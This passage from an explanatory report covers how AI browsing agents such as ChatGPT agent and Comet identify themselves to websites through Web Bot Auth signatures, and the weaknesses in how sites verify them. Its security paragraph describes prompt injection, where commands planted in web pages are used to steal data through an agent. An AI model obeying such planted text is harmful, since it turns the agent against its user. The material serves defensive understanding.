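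The ruling, like the robots.txt exemption for user requests, gives providers a reason to present their agents as the customer's tools. A provider that does so now has a good defense against a federal hacking claim in the western states, at least if its agent works as Comet does. Declaring the agent's name doesn't strengthen that defense, and it makes the agent easier to block.

A simple model shows how the law and a shop's own policy combine. Let V be what a provider earns from its agent's visits to a shop, and r the chance that the shop refuses the agent if it declares itself. Let p be the chance that hiding leads to a legal penalty, and F the size of that penalty. If an undeclared agent always gets in, hiding pays when

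rV > pF

Suppose V = 100 and F = 1,000, in any currency. At a shop that refuses every declared agent, r is 1 and hiding is profitable as long as p is below 10%. If the shop refuses only one declared agent in ten, hiding is profitable only when p is below 1%. The appeals court lowered p by weakening one kind of claim, and a successful contract suit would raise it again. Shops can also encourage agents to declare themselves by refusing fewer of those that do, which lowers r. A consultant quoted by PPC Land said almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were keen to work with agents, so Amazon's refusal may be unusual.

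The ruling may also affect where agents run. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. A provider can follow that advice by running its agent on the customer's computer, but websites then can't verify the agent against the provider's address list. Running the agent on the provider's servers makes it easier to verify but weakens the provider's claim to the defense that worked for Perplexity.

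This defense may weaken as agents act more independently. A customer who asks an assistant for batteries and watches it buy them is plainly using a tool. The visitor is harder to identify when a customer tells the assistant once to keep the house supplied and it places an order three months later. ZwillGen notes that the court left open the possibility that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access.

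Amazon argues for declared names mainly on security grounds. An assistant can mistake text on a web page for an instruction from its user, so an attacker can plant commands there, a technique called prompt injection. Kaba cites reports that attackers could use Comet in this way to steal data. If Amazon knew which sessions the assistant was controlling, it could restrict them when researchers found a new flaw, or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. When Comet identifies itself as Chrome, Amazon has to find those sessions by fingerprint or put every Chrome customer through the same checks. Amazon adds that customers who get a poor price or lose data through an assistant may blame the store.

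Educated Guesswork doubts that this risk alone explains the lawsuit, because a serious flaw in an ordinary browser can do as much damage. However, such flaws are valuable, so attackers are unlikely to use one to steal goods from Amazon, whereas prompt injection could become cheap enough for that. The security argument is therefore a reasonable case for telling Amazon when an assistant is acting. It gives less support to a complete ban, which would also stop customers who understand the risk from using an assistant.

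## How ChatGPT agent signs its requests

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, like Perplexity's Comet, identifies itself as Chrome when it opens a web page. But it also signs its requests, so a website can check whether they come from the service at chatgpt.com. The signatures follow Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that lets automated clients prove their identity without relying on a name or a network address.

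### A signed request

On 4 August 2025, Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, asked the agent to open a test page on his website and logged the request. Here it is in shortened form, with the top line inferred from his prompt:

```
GET /test-url-context HTTP/1.1
Host: simonwillison.net
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; ...) ... Chrome/138.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");
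    created=1754340838;keyid="otMqcjr1...";expires=1754344438;
    nonce="_8jbGwfL...";tag="web-bot-auth";alg="ed25519"
Signature: sig1=:1AxfqHoc...:
Signature-Agent: "https://chatgpt.com"
```

The User-Agent header described Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. Willison was using Firefox, so the agent had not copied the User-Agent from his browser.

Meunier and Major (2026) acknowledge in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of Web Bot Auth, that an agent, like other software built on Chromium, may need such a User-Agent string for pages to display properly. The agent can still add its own name. DataDome published a signed request from Amazon's agent browser in which "Amazon-Bedrock-AgentCore-Browser/1.0" follows Chrome's usual text. OpenAI added no such name, so a site that reads only User-Agent strings would not recognize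 ChatGPT agent.

### Private and public keys

A digital signature uses two linked numbers called keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check them. A password works less well because the agent would have to share it with every website, and any of those sites could then use it to impersonate the agent.

A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods that Web Bot Auth allows, shows how this works. Let the public key be the numbers 3 and 33, and the private key be 7. To sign the message 5, the signer raises it to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

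5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14

The signature is 14. To check it, a website raises 14 to the power of 3 and divides by 33:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5

The result matches the message, so the signature is valid. If someone changed the message to 6, the check would still give 5, and the signature would be invalid. A forger could find the right signature for 6 by trying every number up to 32, but real keys are far too large for that. ChatGPT agent uses a different method, Ed25519, which also lets anyone check a signature that only the holder of the private key can make.

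### What the agent signs

The Signature-Input header lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. The agent copies those parts into a short text in a fixed format and signs the text. For Willison's request, the text would be:

```
"@authority": simonwillison.net
"@method": GET
"@path": /test-url-context
"signature-agent": "https://chatgpt.com"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@method" "@path" ...);created=1754340838;...
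```

"Authority" here means the website's host name. The draft requires a signature to cover the Signature-Agent value and either the host name or the full address of the page. ChatGPT agent's signature also covers the method and the path, which ties it to one page.

The "created" and "expires" values count seconds since the start of 1970. The agent signed this request at 20:53:58 UTC, about two seconds before it reached Willison's hosting company, and the signature expired an hour later. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The "nonce" is a random value that a site can record to detect whether the same signed request arrives twice.

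The signature doesn't cover the User-Agent string, so it is not evidence for or against the claim to be Chrome. It also doesn't cover anything after a question mark in the page's address. *Chasing Signatures*, by SeatGeek, a ticket seller that checks these signatures, includes a signed request to search for events. The artist's name comes after the question mark, so changing it would not break the signature. Only changes to the parts a signature covers break it, although SeatGeek writes that any modification does.

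### How a website checks the signature

1. The website reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches OpenAI's key directory from chatgpt.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory, unless it has a recent copy. The encrypted connection confirms that chatgpt.com served the directory.
2. It looks for the public key whose fingerprint matches "keyid". The fingerprint is a short code computed from the key. The copy of the directory that Castle published in 2025 lists a key with the same fingerprint as the one in Willison's log.
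3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received.
4. It checks the signature against that text with the public key, and checks that the signature has not expired.

The rebuilt text has to match the agent's exactly, including every quotation mark and line break. At first, SeatGeek's engineers got the quotation marks wrong and mistakenly included the part of the address after the question mark. Once the check worked, it added 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds to each ChatGPT request, about 3% of the average delay at the company's gateway.

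A site's saved copy of a key directory can go out of date, just as a saved address list can. Castle's copy gives the key's expiry date as 8 August 2025, but SeatGeek's example shows a request the agent signed with the same key on 11 August. OpenAI had presumably extended the date in the meantime. A site that enforced the date in the earlier copy would have rejected a genuine request.

Meunier and Major recommend that sites distinguish three outcomes:

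| Outcome | Meaning | How Willison's request could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature and the key are valid | The site finds the key and every check succeeds |
| Invalid | A check of the signature, the key or the time fails | Someone changes the path, or the request arrives after 21:53:58 |
| Unverified | The site lacks the information to decide | The site has no saved key and cannot reach chatgpt.com |

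AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells websites a firewall that similarly labels signed requests as verified, invalid, expired or from an unknown bot.

The draft advises sites to treat an unverified request as one signal among several, because a failure to fetch the keys isn't evidence about who sent the request. SeatGeek is stricter and rejects signed requests it can't verify. This blocks more forgeries, but it could also block the real agent if OpenAI's directory were unavailable for long enough.

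These outcomes apply only to signed requests. A forger can drop the signature headers and call itself Chrome, and the site will know no more about it than about any other visitor. A forger can also send a Signature-Agent header naming chatgpt.com with a made-up signature. Under the draft, sites should therefore not base any decision on that header's value until they have fetched the keys and checked the signature.

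### What a valid signature proves

If Willison's request passed the check, he would know that someone holding the private key for a public key published at chatgpt.com had signed the host name, method, path and Signature-Agent value. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the request is authorized.

A site's operator can connect the request to OpenAI only because they already know that OpenAI controls chatgpt.com. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures, so the operator has to consider which domain a signature belongs to as well as whether it is valid.

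The real agent can still do harm, because its users choose its tasks. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as one that end users can control. SeatGeek kept its firewall rules and rate limits for signed requests in case an agent is compromised or badly built. The signature also doesn't identify the user, so it can't show that a customer authorized a purchase.

The signature doesn't always identify the product either. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer projects, whose Cloud browser also signs as chatgpt.com. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that bot filters recognize it under existing entries such as "ChatGPT Agent". A site that allowed ChatGPT agent in 2025 could therefore be admitting a new product without deciding to. The Cloud browser could not sign in to websites or make payments at launch, which limited the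 risk. The draft recommends separate keys and directories for agents that a provider wants sites to tell apart.

A site owner can identify a visitor correctly and still be wrong about why it came. About a minute after ChatGPT agent visited Willison's test page, the page received a request from Microsoft's Bingbot. A second test page received one from the Russian search engine Yandex. Willison confirmed both identities and concluded that ChatGPT was leaking the addresses of pages it visited, but the cause was a Cloudflare feature he had switched on himself, which notified search engines about his pages. A signature on the crawlers' requests would not have corrected his mistake.

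### Why OpenAI signs

OpenAI wanted websites to recognize and admit ChatGPT agent. *OpenAI Use Case*, Panero's slides for a July 2025 IETF meeting, gave three reasons existing methods fell short. Lists of IP addresses change often, and the changes break things. Anyone can forge an ordinary header. A standard for signatures already existed, but each website had to set up the keys by hand, which is impractical for an agent that may visit any site.

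The key directory lets a site that has never dealt with OpenAI find the keys from the request itself. OpenAI can also replace a key without contacting any website, by publishing the new key beside the old one and later removing the old one.

Signing also separates an agent's identity from its network address. A provider can move the agent to another cloud company, and sites will still recognize it. This matters most to small operators, who usually rent cloud addresses that other customers also use or have used before. Meunier and Major point out that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and that the block may come with a bad reputation. Signing requires only a web address where the operator can publish a key.

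Signing could also help agents that run on users' own computers, because no address list can cover them. One example is Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a Block engineer says that Web Bot Auth lets other companies' sites trust Goose.

A signature lets a site recognize a new operator's agent on later visits, but it doesn't give the site a reason to admit the agent. If the agent behaves well for a month, the site can link that record to the address of the operator's key directory, even if the agent's network address changes every day. Chen, Chen and Karray hoped that signatures would keep sites from refusing small developers' agents for having AI names. That will happen only if sites are willing to admit signers they don't yet know.

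A signature also makes an agent easier to block. A shop that wants no agents can use OpenAI's signature to refuse ChatGPT agent without affecting people who use Chrome. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* warns developers that site owners may block or slow down signed agents too.

### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies now use Web Bot Auth, mostly in limited ways.

| Company | Role | Extent |
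|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs | ChatGPT agent and ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser |
| Google | Signs | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| AWS | Signs | Its AgentCore Browser, if the developer turns signing on |
| AWS | Checks | Launched for sites that use CloudFront, its delivery network |
| Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN Security, Vercel | Check | Automatically, for OpenAI's signed agents |
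| DataDome | Checks | As part of its bot protection |
| SeatGeek | Checks | On its own gateway, for ChatGPT's requests |

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking addresses and DNS names because Google doesn't yet sign every request. Google published this guidance in May 2026, about six weeks after it announced Google-Agent. For requests that need a fast reply, Google suggests answering immediately and checking the signature afterwards. A forger would get that one page, but the site could refuse the forger's later requests.

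The companies that check signatures also influence what access a valid signature gives an agent. Since November 2025, AWS's firewall has let agents with verified signatures through by default, according to AWS (2025).

Very few of the legitimate agent sessions that Arkose Labs counted had a verified identity of any kind, so signatures still cover little of the traffic. OpenAI still relies on files of IP addresses for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User.

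The standard is unfinished. Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, announced the first two drafts that April. The IETF then set up a working group, and IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists April 2026 as the target for sending a finished specification to the body that approves standards. The group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft as a working document until 1 September 2026. Major works at Google, so both authors work for companies with a large stake in the result.

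Existing software also has to be updated as the draft changes. The Signature-Agent header in Willison's log contains only an address in quotation marks, and OpenAI's help page still describes that form. The September draft requires a label before the address, as in Google's g="https://agent.bot.goog", but lets sites accept the older form.

### Gatekeepers and anonymous access

Critics of Web Bot Auth worry about who will decide which signatures count. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that if acceptance depends on Cloudflare's registry and rules, new and specialized agents will start at a disadvantage. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* also questions Cloudflare's plan to keep an index of agents it has approved.

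The protocol doesn't require such an index. Any site can fetch any signer's keys, and the draft is meant to work without a prior relationship between the agent and the site. But AWS still registers its agent browser with bot-filtering companies and gives them its public keys. It lists four companies whose customers' sites support its signatures, and warns that other sites may still challenge the agent. If Amazon has to make these arrangements, a small developer probably does too. SeatGeek's difficulties also suggest why many sites would leave the checking to an intermediary.

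Under its charter, the working group is supposed to avoid creating "architectural bottlenecks" and to address effects on the openness of the web. Several participants at its November 2025 meeting doubted that the plan did so, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Mark Nottingham warned that reputations build up over time, which could concentrate the market in a few bots. Daniel Gillmor feared that signatures would give well-resourced providers preferential access while the contest between sites and other bots continued as before. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care who runs a bot, or only how it behaves.

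Others wanted to protect anonymous access. Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, to check what price a shop shows an anonymous customer. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it a lower price than ordinary customers pay, or block it.

Meunier replied that the proposal had moved to a solution too quickly, but he also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. The current draft answers part of the objection by making signatures optional, and it states that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for treating a visitor differently. But the draft still lets each site decide how to treat unsigned visitors, and AWS tells site owners they can accept only signed bots. Bots that need to visit those sites would then have to sign their requests.

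EFF made a similar argument in June 2026, warning that sites could use cryptographic identification to block competitors or critics, or to demand payment from researchers, archivists and startups that can't afford it. The same month, AWS (2026) announced a service that lets sites charge bots for access and set different rules depending on whether a bot has a verified signature. The service shows that EFF's concern about payment was realistic, but not that the protocol will close the web, since sites can also charge bots without signatures and some publishers badly need the income.

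*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for a bot to prove that it has been approved without revealing which bot it is. The bot registers with an organization called an anchor, which checks that it meets a published policy, such as belonging to a registered company. When the bot visits a new site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the anchor approved the bot and that the bot has not already registered with that site during the current period. The site then gives the bot a credential with a usage limit.

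If an anchor has approved 500 bots, a site could limit each of them to 1,000 requests a day without learning which bot made any given request. But the site could not use the credential to block a single bot or review that bot's past visits. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that misuse such as credential stuffing would be harder to detect. The price-checking bot would be only partly helped, because a shop could still recognize it as a bot and show all bots a different price.

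The two approaches share some supporters. Meunier co-wrote the design that the anonymous-credential proposal builds on, and PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* reports that Cloudflare wants visitors to be able to prove good behavior without proving identity. However, anonymous credentials would not remove the intermediaries' power. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large content delivery network might act as an anchor, and it would then decide which bots receive credentials.

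## How a signed identity can be copied or credited to the wrong party

A forger can't produce OpenAI's signature without OpenAI's private key, but may be able to copy a signature that ChatGPT agent has already made, steal the key, or sign with a different key and get a website to credit the request to OpenAI. Meunier and Major discuss these weaknesses in the September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth. Some come from the protocol's design, while others arise only when a website or an agent's developer uses the protocol carelessly. The draft cites no real attack that exploited any of them.

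### Trusting an address without fetching the keys

A site can't trust the Signature-Agent header until it has fetched the keys and checked the signature. A firewall rule that admits any request whose header contains "chatgpt.com" skips both steps, so a forger can get in by sending that header without a signature. The site's owner may also trust the header more than a User-Agent string because it belongs to a security protocol.

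Fetching the keys is also risky, because the sender chooses the address that the site's server will contact. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an attacker could name a machine on the site's private network, which outsiders can't reach but the server can. An attacker could also name a server that returns an enormous file or never finishes replying. The draft advises sites to refuse private addresses and to limit the size and duration of each fetch. A site that deals with only a few agents can instead fetch those agents' directories on its own schedule and ignore all other addresses.

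### Crediting one party's request to another

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes lasting identities for agents, describes two ways for one trading bot to impersonate another. The impostor can try to forge the other bot's signature, which is infeasible without the private key, or it can sign correctly under its own identity and claim to be the other bot. The proposed defense against a false claim is to look up the signer's identity in a shared registry and ignore what the bot says about itself.

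In Web Bot Auth, a website can fall for such a claim if it stores keys in the wrong way. Suppose a shop gives extra access to an agent from shopper.example, a company it knows. It has also had a signed visit from newbot.example, which it doesn't know. The shop fetched both key directories and saved what it found:

| Key fingerprint | Directory that listed the key |
|---|---|
| aX4... | shopper.example |
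| n7Q... | newbot.example |

Newbot's operator now sends a request that names Shopper but carries Newbot's own fingerprint and signature:

```
GET /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shopper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");keyid="n7Q...";...
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

If the shop looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it makes a mistake in three steps:

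1. It searches for n7Q... and finds Newbot's key.
2. It checks the signature with that key. The signature is valid, because Newbot really did sign this text, including the false address.
3. It reads the sender's identity from the Signature-Agent header and gives Newbot the access meant for Shopper.

The shop has combined Newbot's key with Shopper's name, and Newbot didn't have to break any cryptography for this to happen. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key as a pair. A shop that follows this rule searches for shopper.example together with n7Q... and finds no match. It can then fetch Shopper's directory, where n7Q... doesn't appear either, so it doesn't credit the request to Shopper.

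Shopper can't protect itself. The careless shop never contacts Shopper's directory during the attack, so Shopper sees no sign of it, and replacing its keys would not help.

This is a deployment error, but the specification didn't rule it out until an August 2026 version, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), about a year after ChatGPT agent began signing its requests. Sites that wrote their signature-checking software before that version have reason to review how it finds keys.

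### Copying a signed request

Sending a captured message again is called replay. Encryption keeps strangers from reading a request in transit, but the website and its intermediaries can read all of it. Anyone with access to their logs may be able to copy the signature headers. The copy works only at the same website, because the signature covers the host name.

How someone can use a copy depends on what else the signature covers. The draft requires it to cover only the host name and the signer's address. *HTTP Request Signatures* (Ullrich, 2025) includes an example that covers only this minimum. Ullrich, dean of research at the security training institute SANS.edu, found it in the logs of a decoy server that a crawler called SitesOverPagesBot had visited. The table compares this example with the ChatGPT agent request that Willison logged.

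| | SitesOverPagesBot | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parts covered, besides the signer's address | Host name | Host name, method and path |
| Lifetime | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| What a copy could request | Any page or action on the site | The same page again |

Suppose an attacker copies the headers from an agent's visit to a shop's homepage. If the signature covers only the host name, the attacker can attach the copied headers to a POST request for the login page and try stolen passwords under the agent's verified identity until the signature expires. If it also covers the method and path, the headers work only for the homepage. Ullrich's post includes the crawler's full signature, but this was harmless because the signature had expired more than nine hours before publication.

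The low minimum is a weakness of the design, although an agent's developer can choose to cover more. Covering the full address would also protect the text after a question mark, but intermediaries sometimes reorder that text, which breaks the signature. The draft therefore suggests covering individual search terms instead.

To protect the body of a request, such as the contents of an order form, an agent must add a header with a short code computed from the body. Without it, someone who copied a signed order could resubmit it with a different delivery address. Meunier and Major leave this header optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and because the agent would have to hold each body in memory before sending it. That reasoning suits crawlers better than shopping agents. In Cequence's sample, about one agent visit in seven went beyond reading and comparing.

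To reject replayed signatures, a site has to store each signature's random nonce until the signature expires, so longer lifetimes require more storage. At 100 signed requests a second, a site would store 30,000 nonces for five-minute signatures and 8.64 million for 24-hour ones. All its servers also have to share one record, because if each of 20 servers kept its own, an attacker could use the same copied signature once on each. The draft lets sites decide whether to check nonces, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation recommends short lifetimes to make replay less likely.

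WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that replaying a long-lived signature could also lead to duplicate bills on websites that charge for each visit.

### When someone steals a key

A thief who has an agent's private key can sign new requests instead of copying old ones. The provider can respond by replacing the matching public key in its directory. But websites keep copies of the directory, for 24 hours in the draft's example.

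Suppose a provider removes a stolen key at noon on Monday. How long the key keeps working depends on when each website last fetched the directory:

| Last fetch before removal | Next fetch | Time the stolen key still works |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 1 p.m. | Monday, 1 p.m. | 1 hour |
| Monday, midnight | Tuesday, midnight | 12 hours |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | 23 hours |

If websites fetch the directory at times spread evenly over the day, half of them will still accept the key 12 hours after its removal. Limiting sites to reusing a copy for one hour would cut the average delay from 12 hours to 30 minutes, but each busy site would fetch the directory 24 times as often.

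An outage can extend the delay. Under the draft, a site must not erase its saved copies of a provider's keys when a fetch fails, because otherwise a provider whose directory went down would lose its verified identity everywhere. But this rule also means that sites keep accepting a stolen key if the directory is unreachable when they try to refresh their copies.

This weakness is part of the design, because the draft defines no way to revoke a key and no channel for warning websites. According to the draft, short signature lifetimes are the only measure that acts faster than a directory refresh, but they help only against copied signatures, because a thief with the key can sign every request afresh. An expiry date on the key itself limits how long a stolen key is useful. The key in the draft's example is valid for 30 days, so a site that enforces the expiry date will stop accepting it after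 that, even if the directory is down. Providers could shorten this period by replacing their keys more often.

### Signatures that work like passwords

Under Web Bot Auth, an agent is supposed to sign each request as it sends it, but some agents reuse one signature for months. Shopify, which hosts online stores, creates reusable signatures for its merchants. Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026) announced that bots that don't sign their requests would face its strictest rate limits from 30 May. This affected merchants who use outside tools to check their own stores. According to http.dev's reference page *Signature-Agent*, merchants can generate the three signature headers in their store settings and paste them into such a tool.

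Lumar, which makes a crawling tool, tells customers that these signatures can last up to three months, about 90 times the longest lifetime the draft recommends and more than 2,000 times the lifetime of ChatGPT agent's signature. A signature that has to work for every page of a store also can't be tied to one path.

Anyone who obtains the three values can use them, like a password, and merchants have to pass them on. Webeyez's *Shopify bot detection white listing* instructs merchants to send theirs to Webeyez, a monitoring company. Meunier and Major list "asking users to copy long-lived signatures into third-party tools" among the practices to avoid, though they don't mention Shopify.

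A leaked signature would do limited damage. According to PowerMapper's *Scanning pages with Web Bot Auth*, each signature works for one exact host name, so one made for example.com fails at www.example.com. A thief could crawl one store more easily but would still need a password to enter a customer's account. Many merchants may find that risk acceptable. But they can learn little from the signature about who is crawling, because the Signature-Agent value is always shopify.com, whether the request comes from Lumar, Webeyez or a thief.

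Developers can also weaken signatures by using one private key for several unrelated agents, because a theft from one agent then exposes all of them. They may also leave a test key in place when their agent goes live. The standard for HTTP signatures includes example private keys for testing software, so anyone can sign as an agent that uses one of them. The draft tells sites to reject known test keys. It also warns developers not to copy the settings of its sample signatures, some of which cover only the minimum and stay valid for 100 years.

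### Valid signatures from unknown signers

Even if everyone avoided these mistakes, a forger could still sign correctly from its own domain, perhaps one that resembles a provider's. For instance, chatgpt.com.agents.example starts with OpenAI's address but belongs to whoever owns agents.example. A signature from that domain would pass every check in the draft.

OpenAI gives its genuine address as https://chatgpt.com, so software that compares the whole address will not confuse it with the forgery. A firewall rule that looks for "chatgpt.com" anywhere in the header would accept the forgery, and a person reading the logs might too. Google's genuine address, agent.bot.goog, could be mistaken for a forgery because it looks less official than many addresses a forger could invent.

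A forger may not need their own domain, because the draft lets agents publish keys at any address on a host, as well as at the standard location reserved for the domain's operator. On a website that accepts file uploads, a user might be able to publish a key under the site's name. Other sites therefore need to treat the full address, not just the host name, as the signer's identity.

Signatures let a site build a record of an agent's behavior, but an agent with a bad record can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major write that the protocol does not try to prevent this. New addresses can be free, since subdomains such as a.newbot.example and b.newbot.example count as different signers. If a site allowed every unknown signer 1,000 requests a day, an operator with 50 such addresses could send 50,000. The site could set one limit for the whole domain, but the operator could then register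 more domains.

Reputation has to come from somewhere else, such as the site's own records or an intermediary. Cloudflare, for example, lists the key directory at chatgpt.com as OpenAI's. Without such recognition, a small operator may gain little from signing. A post on Shopify's developer forum, *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*, describes a crawler called PurveyorsBot that signs with its own domain. When it ran on Oracle's cloud, Shopify's stores immediately refused it with a "too many requests" error. From a home connection, the same signed identity worked for all 28 stores or store feeds tested. This is one operator's account and the cause is unclear, but the network address seems to have mattered more than the signature.

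### What an agent can state about itself

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that agents publish a description of themselves. They call this file a Signature Agent Card. Their example, in shortened form, looks like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://example.com/bot",
  "client_name": "Example Bot",
  "logo_uri": "https://example.com/logo.png",
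  "web_bot_auth": {
    "rfc9309-compliance": false,
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "search",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps"
  }
}
```

This bot does not commit to following robots.txt, the standard defined in RFC 9309. It opens pages when a user asks for them and uses them for search. Its expected rate is 10 requests a second on average and 100 at most. The proposal also describes registries, which are lists of cards and key directories that a website can download.

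A valid card shows only that whoever controls its address published it. Guerreiro and colleagues tell sites not to treat its contents as verified behavior, but a site can check some of them against its own logs.

| Statement on the card | Can a website check it? |
|---|---|
| Expected request rate | Yes, for its own traffic |
| Expected User-Agent string | Yes, by comparing it with the requests |
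| Compliance with robots.txt | It can catch violations on its own pages, but can't confirm that the agent complies elsewhere |
| A user asked for the page | No |
| Purpose | No, because the agent uses the page after it has left the site |
| Name and logo | Not from the card, since anyone can copy them |

Yet access depends most on whether a user asked for the visit and what the visit is for, as OpenAI's exemption from robots.txt and Cloudflare's default for pages with ads show. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that an agent can include its purpose in the signed part of a request. This would stop anyone from altering the stated purpose in transit, but the agent could still state a false one.

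The name and logo could even help an impostor. If a site's software displayed them instead of the signer's address, a forger could copy both from a well-known provider, and the site's owner would again be trusting a name that the sender chose.

Statements that a site can check are useful as commitments. If an agent promises to follow robots.txt and then fetches a disallowed page, the site can count the violation against the agent's address. To convince others, the site would need a signature that covers the path. If the signature covers only the host name, the site itself could have attached it to a request for the disallowed page.

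A registry's operator can sign the list of agents to prove who compiled it, but the proposal sets no standard for admitting them, so a listing is only as reliable as the operator's own checks. A widely used registry could also give its operator the gatekeeping power that critics of Web Bot Auth fear.

### Why attacks may be hard to see

The published counts of impersonation provide little evidence about these weaknesses because HUMAN Security and GreyNoise both measured false User-Agent strings rather than misused signatures. Attackers have also had little reason to misuse signatures while many sites admit unverified visitors. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* described the use of signatures as still niche in August 2026.

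A signed identity is now more valuable because Shopify gives signed requests higher rate limits and the AWS firewall admits verified agents by default. Sites may have trouble noticing misuse, because a request signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a genuine one, and so does a replayed request unless the site checks nonces. So the lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. Shopify's pasted signatures look like the easiest target, because they can last for months and merchants already send them to other companies.

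## Many users behind one signed agent

A signature from ChatGPT agent points to chatgpt.com no matter which customer set the task. A website can use it to tell OpenAI's agent from an impostor, but not to tell a customer who is buying shoes from one who is testing stolen passwords. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category for agents of this kind, called "signed agents". In November 2026, it gave site owners a way to act against one account that misuses an agent without blocking the agent's other users.

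### Signed agents and verified bots

Cloudflare already kept a list of verified bots, whose operators are open about who they are and what their bots do. Each operator also directs its own bots, as OpenAI does with GPTBot.

Cloudflare set three conditions for a signed agent. An end user, rather than a company, must generally direct it. The platform it runs on must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare checks the signatures. The agent must also comply with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the cloud-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

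Cloudflare also put its own cloud browser, Browser Rendering, in the new category. Browser Rendering can't be a verified bot because its customers choose which pages it opens. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but does qualify as a verified bot because, according to Cloudflare, the company directs the scanner's traffic itself and gives it a separate signature. The distinction isn't very sharp, since members of the public can submit links for the scanner to open.

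The labels have changed since then. Cloudflare's directory now marks ChatGPT agent as "Verified", and a separate field shows who can control it. This field is "direct" for bots that their operators control and "intermediary" for those, like ChatGPT agent, that end users can control. A site owner who reads only "Verified" could miss this difference.

According to Agent Community, an agent that signs its requests joins the list only after its developer applies, meets Cloudflare's policy and reaches a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive.

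Goose fits the category awkwardly because Block designed it to run on the user's own computer, whereas Cloudflare describes the first four agents as remote browsers. Cloudflare doesn't explain in its announcement who holds the signing key when Goose runs locally. If every copy of Goose contained the same private key, anyone could extract it and sign as Goose.

### Borrowing the provider's good name

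A thief can subscribe to an agent and tell it to try stolen passwords at an online shop. The provider may detect this and refuse. If it doesn't, every request arrives with a valid signature, and the thief exploits the provider's reputation without forging anything. A customer can do the same with an ordinary script if the platform signs every request its browsers send.

Browserbase's signature covers all its customers, some of which are companies with users of their own. Browserbase compares the signature to a passport that a website checks before letting the agent through, but a passport identifies a single traveler. If Alice uses a travel app that rents its browsers from Browserbase, the airline's website can verify Browserbase but may learn nothing about the app or Alice.

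Sharing a signature also changes who bears the penalty for misconduct. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, it penalized the company accused of the misconduct. But if a website blocks a signed agent because of one abusive customer, that customer can switch to another agent, while the provider and its honest customers lose access to the site.

Slides for an IETF meeting on Web Bot Auth called agents "guilty by association" with other automated visitors, because much of abuse filtering consists of detecting automation. A signature can distinguish a well-run platform from those visitors, but the platform's customers then depend on each other's behavior instead.

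### Blocking all of an agent's users or none

A site that can identify only the platform has to treat all of the platform's users alike. Cloudflare warned that a site trying to stop one attacker could also block honest people who want to order pizza.

A simple model shows how few abusers it takes. Let a be the share of an agent's users who are abusive, h the harm each one does to the site, and b the profit the site makes from each honest user. If the site can only admit or block everyone, blocking pays when

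ah > (1 − a)b

Suppose 10,000 people use the agent at a shop, which earns $2 from each honest user and loses $500 to each abusive one. With 20 abusers, the shop earns $19,960 and loses $10,000, so it should admit the agent. Admitting the agent becomes unprofitable at 40 abusers, when the shop earns $19,920 and loses $20,000. It would then make sense to block the agent, even though that turns away 9,960 honest customers. If the shop could block the 40 abusers individually, it would keep the full $19,920.

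The same problem affects rate limits. If a site allows each signer 10,000 requests an hour, one customer running many tasks in parallel could use up most of the allowance that all the signer's customers share.

In October 2026, businesses answered the question in different ways. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarizes reporting on several of them. InternetUA's summary, *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), adds what some of the companies said.

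| Business | Treatment of agents | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|
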